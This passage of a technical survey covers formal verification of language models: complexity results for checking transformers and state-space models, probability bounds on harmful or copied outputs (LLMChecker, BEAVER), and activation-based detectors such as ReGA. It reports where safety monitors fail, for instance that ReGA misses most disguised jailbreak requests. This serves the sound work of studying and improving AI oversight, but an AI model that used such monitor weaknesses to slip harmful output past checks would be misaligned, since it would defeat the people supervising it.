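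The transformers learned all five languages inside the fragment and none of the seven outside it, where their best accuracy was 90.0%. They learned to recognize strings that begin with a given symbol, but reached at most 64.8% accuracy at recognizing strings that end with one. On parity, which asks whether a symbol occurs an even number of times, they reached 52.1%, hardly better than guessing. A long short-term memory network, an older recurrent design, learned all twelve languages, so the training data were sufficient.

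The theorem doesn't fully explain these failures. Any finite set of strings can be recognized by a partially ordered automaton that branches like a tree and never rejoins, so the theorem permits a transformer, perhaps a very large one, that classifies every string of up to 500 symbols correctly. Rounding doesn't explain the failures either, since Li and Cotterell used 32-bit numbers and report that attention could cover every earlier position in their tests. The failures reflect the rules the transformers learned in training, which happened to match the theory's boundary. For a component that tracks logins and logouts, perfect results on short logs are therefore weak evidence that it will handle long ones correctly.

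In a second experiment, the transformers had to predict which symbols could come next. They made no mistakes on two languages inside the fragment, but on a language outside it, the best network was right on 98.3% of symbols. If errors were independent, a network with that accuracy would get through 40 symbols without a mistake about half the time.

### What changes when the model reads its own output

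The theorem describes a single pass over a text. A language model generating text makes a new pass after every token, over a text that now includes its own output. Li and Cotterell show that the next-token probabilities in each pass stay within the same fragment of logic, but the loop as a whole can do more. For example, a network that writes 1 after 0 and 0 after 1 needs only the latest token, which it has access to because it makes its prediction at that token's position and not at an end marker. Because each written token serves as memory, the loop alternates between two states forever, which no partially ordered automaton can do.

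How far the theorem applies depends on how much the model may write. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) cites earlier proofs that idealised transformers with a separate decoder for generating output can carry out any computation a computer can. A hard context window makes the memory finite again, and the generation loop is then the chain over token sequences. A checker therefore cannot use the theorem to rule out complicated behavior in a model that writes notes to itself.

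### A small network can need an enormous automaton

An automaton equivalent to a transformer is of little use if it is too large to build. Bergsträßer and colleagues study how large it has to be for transformers with *unique hard attention*, in which each position takes information only from the position with the highest score. A fixed rule breaks ties by selecting the leftmost or the rightmost candidate. No weight can shrink to zero, so these transformers are more powerful than those of Li and Cotterell and recognise every language that full LTL can define.

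Bergsträßer and colleagues start with a network that checks whether a string counts in binary. It accepts strings of the form 0000a#0001b#0010a#…, where the four-bit numbers run from 0000 to 1111. At each # sign, the network attends to the nearest earlier # sign and checks that the number has gone up by one. The shortest string it accepts has 16 blocks. With *N* bits instead of four, the network grows only modestly, but the shortest string has 2^*N* blocks.

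Bergsträßer and colleagues then use the numbers as column addresses. When the count reaches its maximum, it starts again from zero, so the string forms rows of 2^*N* cells. From any cell, attention can jump to the most recent earlier cell with the same address, which is the cell directly above it. The network can therefore check that each row follows correctly from the one before. They choose the rules so that successive rows record a run of a simple program that counts in binary on a tape with 2^*N* digits. The program stops only when every digit is 1, so the shortest accepted string has at least 2^(2^*N*) rows. For *N* = 16, this is 2^65,536, which is also the number of possible values of the 4,096-number vector.

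If an automaton accepts at least one string, it accepts one with fewer symbols than the automaton has states, because a longer run would visit some state twice and we could cut the part between the two visits. An automaton for this language therefore needs more than 2^(2^*N*) states, while the transformer's size is only polynomial in *N*. This gap is doubly exponential, and Bergsträßer and colleagues show that it is never larger than that. A recurrent network with *kD* bits has only 2^(*kD*) states, so it needs at least about 2^*N* bits to recognise the same language.

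The gap makes basic questions about such transformers very hard. One is *emptiness*, whether a network rejects every string. If acceptance means that the model prefers a forbidden token, emptiness means that no prompt can make it do so, which is a typical safety property. A checker can decide emptiness for an automaton in time proportional to the number of states and moves. For transformers with unique hard attention, Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that deciding emptiness and deciding whether two networks accept the same strings are both EXPSPACE-complete, which means they are among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory exponential in the size of the input.

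### Why the published bounds differ

Sälzer and colleagues study the same problem for *encoders*, transformers that read a whole text and return one verdict, and Alsmann and Lange study it for state-space models. They phrase it as *satisfiability*, whether the network accepts at least one string, rather than whether it accepts none. In their results, the problem ranges from undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly for every network, to NP-complete.

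Three more classes appear in the results. NP contains problems for which a computer can verify a proposed solution in polynomial time, and NEXPTIME allows exponential time for the same task. PSPACE contains problems that need only polynomial memory. Each class in the sequence NP, PSPACE, NEXPTIME, EXPSPACE contains those before it.

| Type of network | Does it accept any string? | Source |
|---|---|---|
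| Encoder, hard attention, precision unlimited or growing with the logarithm of the length | Undecidable | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Encoder, fixed precision, repeating position signal | In NEXPTIME | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Encoder, fixed precision, any position signal | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Unique hard attention to earlier positions, ties go to the most recent | EXPSPACE-complete | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
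| Unique hard attention to earlier positions, ties go to the oldest | In NEXPTIME | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
| State-space model, precision unlimited or growing with the logarithm of the length | Undecidable | Alsmann and Lange |
| State-space model with input-dependent diagonal matrices, constant precision of at least 6 bits | PSPACE-complete | Alsmann and Lange |

Precision makes the largest difference. A number with unlimited digits can store an unlimited amount of information. Alsmann and Lange use this to keep two counters in a state-space model's vector, and a program with two counters can perform any computation. The model accepts a string only if the string records a complete run of the program, so deciding whether it accepts anything would solve the halting problem. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, proves the same for recurrent networks by storing the exact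 probabilities of a probabilistic automaton in the vector, which need more and more digits as the automaton reads more input. Precision that grows logarithmically with the text's length is enough for the counters, because a count of up to *n* takes about log₂ *n* bits. With fixed precision, the counters eventually overflow and the construction fails.

With fixed precision, the results for encoders depend on shortening accepted strings. Sälzer and colleagues show that if an encoder with a repeating position signal accepts a very long string, it still accepts the string after a piece whose length is a multiple of the period is cut out. So if the encoder accepts any string, it accepts one of at most exponential length, and guessing that string and running the network on it takes exponential time. This bound does not hold for the transformers of Bergsträßer and colleagues, as the counting example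 shows.

Both groups allow fixed precision, so the difference comes from how attention treats order. In the encoders, every position can attend to the whole text, and hard attention averages over all positions that tie for the highest score. Unique hard attention can select the most recent of any number of matches, and the counting example needs this to find the cell in the row above. When ties go to the oldest match instead, the problem's complexity drops to NEXPTIME.

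This last case is the closest to Li and Cotterell's theorem, because these transformers recognise the same languages as the soft-attention networks in that theorem. The bound does not necessarily carry over, since two types of network can recognise the same languages at very different sizes. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave size open for soft attention with fixed precision. Sälzer and colleagues also relied on hard attention for their hardness results and did not know whether the same results would hold for soft attention. Bergsträßer and colleagues report that later work by Sälzer and others in 2026 partly settled this by proving that verification is undecidable for soft attention with finite but unbounded precision, even without positional encodings.

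Fixed-precision state-space models are easier to check than transformers because the checker doesn't have to store earlier tokens. It guesses a string one token at a time, updates the model's state vectors after each token and discards the old ones. For the 32-layer model, the vectors take up about 262 kilobytes. The checker also needs a counter to know when to stop, since Alsmann and Lange show that if the model accepts any string, it accepts one of at most 2^(2*Ldb*) tokens. Together, the vectors and counter take up less than a megabyte. However, the check can take too long, because a real computer cannot be relied on to guess the right string and may have to try an astronomical number of them. A checker for a transformer cannot save memory in the same way, since later tokens can attend to any earlier one.

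Checking remains hard at low precision. Alsmann and Lange translate formulas of LTLf, the variant of LTL for finite runs, into state-space models that use only six-bit numbers. Each model accepts a string exactly when the string, read backwards, satisfies the formula. Checking these models is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether an LTLf formula is satisfiable, which is PSPACE-complete. The construction needs matrices that change with the model's input. For models with a constant matrix, Alsmann and Lange prove only that the problem is NP-hard when the precision is part of the problem's input, so these models may be easier to check.

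Limiting the length of the text makes all the problems decidable at any precision. Their complexity class depends on how the limit is written, though the work needed for a given network does not. If the limit is written in unary, so that a limit of n adds n symbols to the input, satisfiability is NP-complete for both encoders and state-space models. If it is written in binary, the encoder problem is NEXPTIME-complete, because a limit of one million tokens takes only 20 digits to write.

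### What this means for one trained network

Results of this kind describe how the effort of checking grows across all networks of a type, including those designed to be difficult. They imply that no method can be fast, conclusive and correct on every network. For a single trained network with a particular context window, the answer is a fixed yes or no, and we can't tell from complexity theory how long it takes to find.

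The hard cases contain exact counters or simulate small programs. No theorem shows that training on ordinary text produces either, and Bergsträßer and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether transformers can learn very compact solutions. They suggest looking for types of transformer that cannot encode large counters, because these might be easier to verify. A network may also have a very small automaton. For example, a network that rejects every input needs only one state. But relying on this requires first proving that the network has such an automaton, which is the problem the checker had to solve.

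A problem in a low complexity class can still be hard in practice. Checking an automaton for emptiness takes time polynomial in the number of states, but the recurrent network above may have 2^65,536 states. Conversely, engineers regularly solve problems that are hard in the worst case. Deciding whether an LTL formula can be true is PSPACE-complete, yet LTL is a standard language for model checkers.

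Sälzer and colleagues note that these hardness results don't directly apply to existing verification methods for transformers, because those methods are all incomplete, meaning that they sometimes give no answer. Alsmann and Lange suggest translating the question into a formula for a solver that handles both logic and arithmetic. Verification has progressed furthest for simple feed-forward networks, which have an annual verification competition, while Bergsträßer and colleagues consider transformers largely out of reach.

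Finding a violation can also be far easier than proving that none exists. One run of the network is enough to confirm that a particular prompt makes the model prefer the forbidden token. Proving that no such prompt exists is practical when there are few prompts to try. A controller that fills three slots in a fixed template, each with one of 12 approved commands, can produce only 1,728 prompts, so a program can run the network on all of them.

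## Checking a bounded tree of likely continuations

Most texts that a language model could write are extremely unlikely, so a checker can start from a fixed prompt, follow only the most likely continuations for a few tokens, and track how much probability it leaves out. Gross and colleagues built a tool called LLMChecker that does this and passes the resulting Markov chain to Storm. They first tested whether next-token probabilities are concentrated enough for this to work. On 153 prompts from a public collection, for Google's Gemma models, the three most likely next tokens had a combined probability of more than 90% on average. Llama 2 needed more tokens to reach 90%.

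### How LLMChecker builds the chain

The user supplies a prompt, the number of tokens *L* to look ahead, a scoring function, a PCTL query and two limits, α and *k*. The tool runs the language model on the prompt and keeps the possible next tokens in descending order of probability until their probabilities add up to at least α or it has kept *k* tokens. For example, if the possible next tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.35, 0.1 and 0.05, and α = 0.8, the tool keeps the first two, which add up to 0.85, as long as *k* is at least 2. With *k* = 1 it keeps only the first.

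Each kept token leads to a new state, which is the old text plus that token. The remaining probability, 0.15 in the example, goes to a terminal state that stands for every continuation the tool dropped. Gross and colleagues chose not to rescale the kept probabilities to add up to one, so each path in the chain has exactly the probability that the language model gives it. The tool repeats this process for every new text until the texts are *L* tokens longer than the prompt.

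In the tests for gender bias, the score is positive if a text leans towards male terms and negative if towards female terms. A state consists of the step number, this score and a unique identifier. Without the identifier, two different texts with the same score could become one state, even though the language model may continue them differently. Since no two texts merge, the chain is a tree, and its only loops are at the terminal states. The tool writes the tree in the PRISM language and passes it to Storm with a query such as P(F gender > 0), the probability that the text scores as male at some point.

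### Results and running times

The table shows this query for the prompt "The player won because", with α = 0.8, *k* = 15, *L* = 5 and temperature 1.

| Model | States | Encoding (s) | Building and checking (s) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 11 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.0000 |
| Gemma-7B | 94 | 7 | 0.3 | 0.0000 |
| Gemma-2B | 16,913 | 2,662 | 55 | 0.0020 |
| Genstruct-7B | 28,528 | 3,031 | 258 | 0.0224 |
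| Llama-2-7B | 188,108 | 19,128 | 14,025 | 0.0003 |
| Mistral-7B | 255,085 | 23,023 | 25,020 | 0.0365 |

Mistral-7B took more than 13 hours in total for five tokens of text. The matching query for female terms gave 0.0030.

The number of states depends on how evenly a language model spreads its probability. The tool produces BERT's 11 states if a single token reaches the threshold at every step: five texts to continue, five terminal states for dropped text and one final text. Gemma-7B's 94 states fit a tree with exactly two kept tokens at every step. These are the two smallest state models in the table, and both have a probability of zero, but Gross and colleagues report that neither BERT nor Gemma-7B produced useful output for this prompt.

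They also measured copying by calculating how likely the next five tokens after the prompt "Lolita, light of my life," were to make the text more than 90% similar to the novel. With α = 0.9 and *k* = 5, the probability was 0.06 for Gemma-2B and 0.33 for Gemma-7B, and each run took less than three minutes. In another test, they replaced "player" with different synonyms. "Athlete" and "champ" led to male terms much more often than "contestant" and "jock".

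### What the reported probability means

Gross and colleagues call these results exact, which is true of the truncated chain. For the language model itself, each gender result is a lower bound, because every kept text that scores as male has the same probability in the model as in the chain, and some of the dropped texts may also score as male.

The true value can exceed the lower bound by at most one minus the *retained mass*, the share of the model's output probability that the tree still represents. If the cap *k* never takes effect, the kept continuations of each kept text hold at least a fraction α of its probability, so after *L* steps the tree retains at least α^*L*. For α = 0.8 and *L* = 5 this is 0.8^5 ≈ 0.328, so as much as 0.672 of the probability may be unexamined. Adding this to the lower bound for Mistral-7B puts the probability of a male term within five tokens between 0.0365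 and about 0.709. For Gemma-7B, the reported value is zero, so the probability could be as high as 0.672.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the text gets longer. With α = 0.8, the guaranteed retained mass for a 100-token answer is about 2 × 10^−10. Guaranteeing 90% over 100 tokens would require an α of about 0.999, so the tool would keep far more tokens at each step.

If the cap does take effect, the tree may retain less than α^*L*, and Mistral's figures suggest that the cap often took effect. Its chain has 490,635 transitions. A tree with 255,085 states has 255,084 transitions between different states, so the other 235,551 must be loops at terminal states. The tool therefore continued the remaining 19,534 texts, keeping an average of about 13 tokens for each. An average so close to the cap of 15 is hard to explain unless many texts reached the cap, so the upper bound of 0.709 may not hold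 either.

Storm could compute a valid upper bound from the same chain with one more query. A kept text is certain not to count only if it reaches full length without scoring as male. One minus the total probability of such texts is an upper bound, whether or not the cap took effect. This bound is tighter than the one obtained by adding all the dropped mass, because a text that has already scored as male counts however it continues.

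Three runs on Gemma-2B show the effect of the cap on the male-gender query.

| α | *k* | States | Encoding (s) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 32,000 | 9,637 | 637 | 0.005 |
| 1.0 | 9 | 911 | 35 | 0.004 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 499 | 29 | 0.004 |

The cap cannot have taken effect in the first run, since the whole tree has fewer than 32,000 states. Gross and colleagues list the length as two tokens, but three steps with nine kept tokens and one terminal state per text give exactly 911 states (1 + 10 + 90 + 810). With three steps, the first run retains at least 0.9^3 = 0.729 of the probability, so the true value is between 0.005 and 0.276. In the second run α^*L* equals 1, which would mean that the tool dropped nothing, but it dropped every token after the ninth at each step. Between the first and last runs, the cap removed 95% of the states and lowered the result by only 0.001. This is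 encouraging for the cap, but the comparison doesn't cover the texts that both runs left out.

Lower bounds also cannot rank models. If the cap never took effect in the copying test, the true probability is between 0.06 and 0.47 for Gemma-2B and between 0.33 and 0.74 for Gemma-7B. These ranges overlap, so the test does not prove that Gemma-7B copies more.

The score given to the terminal state for dropped text affects the answer to queries about what always holds. If that score meets the condition, the result counts dropped text as good and is an upper bound. If it doesn't, the result counts dropped text as bad and is a lower bound. Gross and colleagues asked how likely a story is to stay readable for ten tokens, with α = 0.6 and *k* = 3, and got 0.0158 for Gemma-2B and 0.0000 for Llama-2-7B. They conclude that Gemma-2B's text is slightly more readable, but the difference could come from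 how much of each model's text the tool kept. Since 0.6^10 is about 0.006, the tree may contain less than 1% of what each model would write.

### Harmful mass behind a refusal

A lower bound can still be a useful measurement. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) uses the same α and *k* rule in a method called bounded continuation analysis. A second language model classifies each text at the end of the tree as harmful or not, and the program adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones to get the *bounded harmful mass*.

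They made two changes that save time. Their program continues all texts of the same length in one batch, so it needs at most *L* sequential rounds of model calls instead of a number that can grow like *k*^*L*. It also doesn't use Storm. For a property that concerns intermediate texts, it solves the chain's equations one at a time, from the final texts back to the prompt. This works because the tree has no loops, and it takes time proportional to the number of states.

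Kapoor and colleagues tested four models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. When the models always chose the most likely token, none of their answers was harmful. But the bounded harmful mass was 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.004 for the two Qwen2.5 models and 0.211 for Mistral-7B. Testing only the most likely answer would therefore not distinguish the four models, although a user who samples from Mistral-7B has a considerable chance of getting a harmful answer.

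To test whether bounded harmful mass predicts how often a model's answers are harmful, the researchers took 30 of the requests in 18 wordings each and sampled 100 complete answers to each of the 540 prompts. A different classifier labeled the answers. The rank correlation between the measure and the share of harmful answers was 0.53 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.61 for Mistral-7B, and 0.72 and 0.73 for the two Qwen models. The measure is therefore a reasonable guide to which prompts deserve more testing, but it is far from a substitute for sampling.

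Capping the number of tokens kept at each step weakens the guarantee, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it fails when the cap takes effect. For a later experiment with the same process, they give the settings α = 0.99, *k* = 2 and *L* = 8. If the cap never took effect, the tree would retain at least 0.99^8, or 92%, of the probability. But with *k* = 2, this requires the two most likely tokens to have a combined probability of at least 99% at every step. If they have 90%, the tree retains 43%, and if they have 70%, it retains less than 6%. A model that words its answers in many different ways loses more probability to the cap and may look safer than it is, so a difference as small as that between 0.002 and 0.004 means little.

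### Lower bounds from any part of the tree

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* that any part of the full tree gives a valid lower bound, even if it doesn't follow the α and *k* rule, provided that a harmful text stays harmful whatever comes after it. The search can then stop at the first harmful prefix and count its whole probability.

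The search can therefore use unreliable hints about where to look. Nazeri and colleagues compare the network's activations on harmful and harmless example answers, and start with texts that are fairly likely and whose activations resemble those of the harmful examples. If the hint is wrong, the search finds less of the harmful text, and the bound is weaker but still valid.

Sampling often fails to give a positive lower bound on the probability of a rare event. The Clopper–Pearson interval is the standard way to turn a count of harmful samples into a range for the true probability. If none of *n* samples is harmful, the 95% interval runs from 0 to 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*). For 100 samples the upper end is 0.036, and the lower end stays at zero until a sample is harmful. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, sampling gave a lower bound of zero in every comparison Nazeri and colleagues reported.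 Their search gave positive lower bounds in nearly all of them, but these ranged from about 10^−34 to 10^−6.

Bounds this small have limited use, since a model that can produce any token gives every text some positive probability. If the lower bound is 10^−6, the true probability could be 10^−6 or 3%. The harmful texts that the search finds may be more useful to a developer than the bound, since they can serve as training examples.

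Lower bounds work much better for memorised text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely a model is to reproduce a training passage with a few tokens changed. There are too many acceptable versions to check them all. For a 50-token passage and a vocabulary of 32,000, allowing up to two substituted tokens gives more than 10^12. Cooper and colleagues therefore use beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most likely partial texts at each step, usually 20, and discards the others. They then get a lower bound by adding up the exact probabilities of the surviving texts that are close enough to the original.

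For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the bound for Llama 2 7B was about 0.01, or 89% of the estimate from 10,000 samples. Computing it took roughly as much computation as drawing 20 samples, and 20 actual samples produced no match. A reliable sampling estimate for a passage with probability 0.001 would need about 100,000 samples. Counting near copies also matters. For OLMo 2 32B, 2.57% of the tested Wikipedia passages had at least a 0.001 probability of appearing with minor changes, compared with 1.42% for exact copies.

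The *Lolita* query in LLMChecker is similar, but its tree can grow exponentially with length, which makes a 50-token passage impractical. The computation for a beam grows only in proportion to length. A beam works here because a memorised passage stays likely at every step, but 20 texts would cover few of the thousands of forms a harmful answer can take. The probability mass that a beam discards also gives an upper bound, but that bound will be close to 1 unless the texts it keeps cover most of what the model would write.

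### Bounds from both sides

To show that a prompt is safe, a checker needs a useful upper bound on the probability of a bad answer. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes both a lower and an upper bound and updates them as the search goes on. It divides the ends of the tree into complete answers that violate a rule, complete answers that satisfy it, and unresolved texts. The lower bound is the total probability of the violating answers, and the upper bound is that total plus the probability of the unresolved texts.

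At each step, the program picks the most likely unresolved text. If the text is a complete answer, the program checks it against the rule. Otherwise, it runs the language model once and replaces the text with all its one-token continuations. Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model that writes a shell command when asked to list files. The rule forbids `rm`, `chmod` and `/etc/passwd`. The first run gives `ls` a probability of 0.60, `echo` 0.15, `rm` 0.12 and `chmod` 0.05, so the program continues with `ls`. After eight runs, no unresolved text has a probability above 0.08, the limit set for the example. Complete answers that satisfy the rule then have a total probability of 0.58, a violating answer has 0.09, and unresolved texts have the remaining 0.33. The probability of a violation is therefore between 0.09 and 0.42.

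The bounds hold after every step because the probabilities at the ends of the tree always add up to one. Continuing a text only divides its probability among its continuations, and checking an answer moves its probability out of the unresolved total. Real vocabularies are too large for the program to store every continuation, so it drops unlikely ones and adds their probability to the unresolved total.

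If no continuation can undo a violation, the program can also check incomplete texts. In the example, it would reject `rm` and `chmod` as soon as they appear, which would save three runs and raise the lower bound from 0.09 to 0.17.

The limit of 0.08 in the example is the *tolerance*, ε. The program stops when every unresolved text has a probability of at most ε. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of search reaches a given tolerance with fewer runs of the language model. A text is never more likely than its beginning, so any method has to continue every incomplete text with a probability above ε to reach the tolerance, and BEAVER continues only those. At each length there are fewer than 1/ε such texts, because their probabilities cannot add up to more than one. For answers of at most 32 tokens and ε = 0.001, BEAVER needs fewer than 32,000 runs, whatever the size of the vocabulary.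 The α and *k* rule has no such limit, because it explores the continuations of a text with probability 0.0001 as thoroughly as those of a text with probability 0.5.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks, with 300 prompts per task. They compared BEAVER with a program that samples complete answers and adds the probability of each new one to the appropriate bound, and gave both the same maximum number of runs. The table shows the average bounds on the probability of a toxic continuation of up to 32 tokens. The prompts included instructions that encouraged offensive language, and an automatic classifier labeled continuations as toxic or not.

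| Model | BEAVER | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.092–0.316 | 0.003–0.346 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.214–0.434 | 0.004–0.448 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.606–0.996 | 0.023–0.998 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.683–0.969 | 0.046–0.980 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.763–0.978 | 0.028–0.989 |

These results support some comparisons between models, unlike those of LLMChecker. On these prompts, the average for Gemma-3-12B is certainly higher than for either Qwen3 model, because its range does not overlap with theirs.

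The two methods differ far more in their lower bounds than in their upper bounds, and early checking probably explains much of this. When BEAVER finds a toxic beginning, it counts every answer that starts that way, while the sampling program counts only the single answer it drew. Another task tested whether the model would output a real email address from a leaked collection, and both programs checked only complete answers. They reached nearly the same verdicts on that task, although sampling needed about 13 times as many runs.

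That task was also the easiest. The answers had at most 16 tokens, and BEAVER's average bounds were at most 0.043 apart after 15 to 26 runs. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the probability of a violation is above 10% and safe otherwise. Completing insecure code was harder, and BEAVER left 120 to 161 of the 300 prompts undecided, depending on the model. Each prompt took about two minutes.

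They also reimplemented the search of Nazeri and colleagues and ran it on 50 prompts per task with two of the models. On the code task, the search identified 12 and 13 prompts as risky, while BEAVER identified 19 and 18. The search could not show that any prompt was safe because it has no upper bound.

### What tighter bounds cost

The gap between the bounds can be large even when the tolerance ε is small, because thousands of texts with probabilities below ε can have a large total probability. On the code task with Qwen3-4B, Wadhwa and colleagues measured an average gap of 0.393 at ε = 0.01, 0.247 at 0.001 and 0.153 at 0.0001. The average number of runs rose from about 220 to 1,160 and then to 6,130. If this trend continued, a gap of 0.01 would take nearly 100 million runs per prompt.

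Changing the sampling rule has a much greater effect. The figures above are for temperature 1 with no tokens removed. At temperature 0.7, with sampling limited to the 20 most likely tokens and the top 80% of the probability, the gap on the same task fell to 0.011 after about 305 runs, and only 9 of the 300 prompts remained undecided. Compared with temperature 1, 142 prompts changed category, mostly from undecided to safe. A company that fixes its sampling settings can therefore get tight bounds with little computation, but the bounds apply only to those settings.

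The bounds also assume that the language model always returns the same probabilities for the same text, but the software did not return exactly the same ones each time. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated a run with identical settings, between 3 and 6 of the 300 prompts changed category. The proof therefore covers only the probabilities the program received during one run.

Bounds for individual prompts can support a statement about a whole population of prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts at random from a much larger set and applied the Clopper–Pearson interval to the number of risky ones. For each of the five models, they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts in the email set were risky. Only the step from 300 prompts to the whole set is statistical, because the bounds for each prompt are certain in the sense above.

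The main limit of all these methods is still length, since they cover between 5 and 128 tokens and a model that reasons before it answers may write thousands. For such models, Wadhwa and colleagues sample the reasoning and compute bounds only for the answer that follows it. They tested two models on the code task, with 50 samples of reasoning for each of 10 prompts. Among the samples whose draft code passed the security check, 22% for one model and 49% for the other led to an answer with more than a 10% probability of insecure code. In the cases they inspected, the draft stopped before the dangerous line, and the answer then added it.

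## Extracting a small automaton from the network

LLMChecker gives every text its own state, so its trees become too large after a few tokens. An automaton can cover texts of any length because many texts lead to the same state. Whoever builds one has to decide which texts share a state. Some researchers merge texts whose activation vectors in the network are close together. Others query the model for next-token probabilities and merge texts that it continues in the same way.

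### Dividing activations into cells

The first method runs the network on a set of texts and records a vector after each token, often from a single layer. Such a vector may contain 4,096 numbers, which is too many to divide into cells, so the method first reduces them with *principal component analysis* (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which the recorded vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Keeping the first *K* directions replaces each vector with *K* numbers.

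The simplest way to form cells is to cut each of the *K* directions into *M* equal intervals, which gives a grid of *M^K* cells. With ten intervals, three directions give 1,000 cells and eight give 100 million. Most stay empty, because the occupied cells cannot outnumber the recorded vectors. *Clustering* avoids the empty cells. The k-means algorithm, for example, places a chosen number of centers among the vectors and assigns each vector to the nearest center, so the modeller sets the number of cells directly.

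Each text then becomes a sequence of cells, and a program counts the moves between them. If 50 of the 200 recorded moves out of cell A go to cell B, the move from A to B gets probability 0.25. The result is a Markov chain with one state per cell.

### From recurrent networks to language models

*Polling Hallucinations in Large Language Models via State Transition Dynamics* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to 1989 work on recurrent networks. The 2018 testing tool DeepCruiser modeled recurrent networks as transition systems over such cells, and in 2019 Dong and colleagues combined the cells with automata learning. A recurrent network's vector is its entire memory, so each cell in these models is a set of complete states.

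In *LUNA*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2023) applied the method to language models. They tried 180 settings on three models and used the resulting chains to detect unusual inputs, adversarial attacks and *hallucinations*, which are confident but false statements. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen bad case as worse than a randomly chosen good one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. They reached 0.83 for adversarial attacks, but the results depended heavily on how they reduced and divided the vectors.

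To detect hallucinations, Zhu and colleagues built one Markov chain from truthful answers and another from false ones. They then calculated how likely each chain was to produce a new answer's sequence of cells. A move with probability 0.3 in the chain for false answers and 0.1 in the other would triple the odds that the answer is false. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions with truthful and false answers, the method achieved an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.73 for four models with 13 billion parameters.

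A *hidden Markov model* did better, with 0.83 to 0.88. It treats each cell as the output of a hidden state. The hidden states form a Markov chain, and each produces the cells with fixed probabilities. By default, Zhu and colleagues use 1,024 directions, 250 cells and 100 hidden states.

They attribute their results to information about the order of the cells, but the formula for the better detector doesn't support this. To classify an answer, they assume that each hidden state depends only on whether the answer is true, not on the previous hidden state. The score is then a product with one factor per token, so reordering the cells would not change it. Order matters only during training, when the model learns which cells belong together.

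The detector's performance also depends on the kind of question. When Zhu and colleagues trained it on some categories of TruthfulQA and tested it on others, its AUROC fell to about 0.7. The labels came from a fine-tuned language model, not from people.

### ReGA's 32 states

According to *ReGA* (Wei, Wu and Sun, 2026), LUNA needs hundreds to millions of states to be effective because it models everything the network represents. *ReGA* keeps only the directions that help separate harmful from harmless texts, so 32 states are enough.

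The extraction starts with 256 ordinary requests and 64 harmful ones. Each is used with and without an answer, which gives 640 texts. A program takes the vector from the network's middle layer at the end of each text, reduces it to eight numbers and sorts the results into 32 clusters. A cluster's safety score is the share of its texts that are harmless. The program then follows the harmless texts token by token and counts the moves between clusters.

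To rate a new text, the program normally adds the safety scores of the last three clusters and the probabilities of the two moves between them. Wei and colleagues give an example that uses the last five clusters, from a request for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities. The first three tokens fall in a cluster with a score of 0.92 and the next two in a cluster with a score of 0.12, so the scores total 3.0. The four moves have probabilities of 0.88, 0.88, 0.01 and 0.00, which total about 1.8. The sum of 4.8 is below the threshold of 5.34, so the program classifies the request as unsafe.

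On new texts from the same two collections, ReGA's average AUROC across six models of about 7 billion parameters was 0.975 for requests alone and 0.985 for requests with answers. ReGA did worse on texts from other sources, and the table shows the average share of these it classified correctly with two thresholds. Wei and colleagues chose the first threshold to maximize accuracy on the 640 texts and the second to accept every harmless text among them.

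| Texts | Highest accuracy | No false alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary texts from other collections | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Harmful texts from other collections | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Harmful requests in disguise | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| The WildJailbreak collection of disguised requests | 0.14 | 0.09 |

ReGA therefore misses most harmful requests that people try to disguise. If harmful requests are rare, many of its warnings are also false. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful and none is disguised. With the first threshold, ReGA would flag 87 of the harmful requests and about 3,000 ordinary ones, so only about 3% of its warnings would be correct.

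ReGA is still a good filter for the time it takes. It needs 0.01 seconds per prompt, whereas asking the language model to judge the prompt takes 2.86 seconds. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, ReGA flagged 81% on average, compared with 56% for a small neural network trained on the same activations and 21% for a general-purpose chain like LUNA's.

The clusters contribute more to these results than the moves do. For requests only, the AUROC is 0.920 with just the safety scores, 0.865 with just the moves, and 0.975 with both. Very few states are needed. On Vicuna, one of the six models, eight clusters and two directions were enough for an AUROC of 0.988, so the chain may capture little more than a single distinction between harmful and harmless text.

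### Why good detection proves nothing

A detector can be useful despite mistakes, but a proof of safety requires an over-approximation, meaning an automaton that includes every move the network can make. Counting moves in recorded texts doesn't guarantee this, because any move absent from those texts gets probability zero. An automaton with 250 cells has 62,500 possible moves. Zhu and colleagues report good detection from as few as 82 labeled answers, which contain only about 1,560 moves if each answer has 20 tokens.

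A move that never occurred in the recorded texts may still be possible. If the texts left a cell 300 times and never went to a particular other cell, that move could have a probability of about 1%, but a model checker would treat it as impossible. Giving every unseen move a small positive probability avoids this, but the checker's answer would then depend on a number the modeller made up.

Vectors in the same cell can also have different futures, so merging them breaks the Markov property, as merging short and long drafts did in the letter example. A reachability probability computed from the chain can therefore be too high or too low, and it is impossible to tell which from the chain alone.

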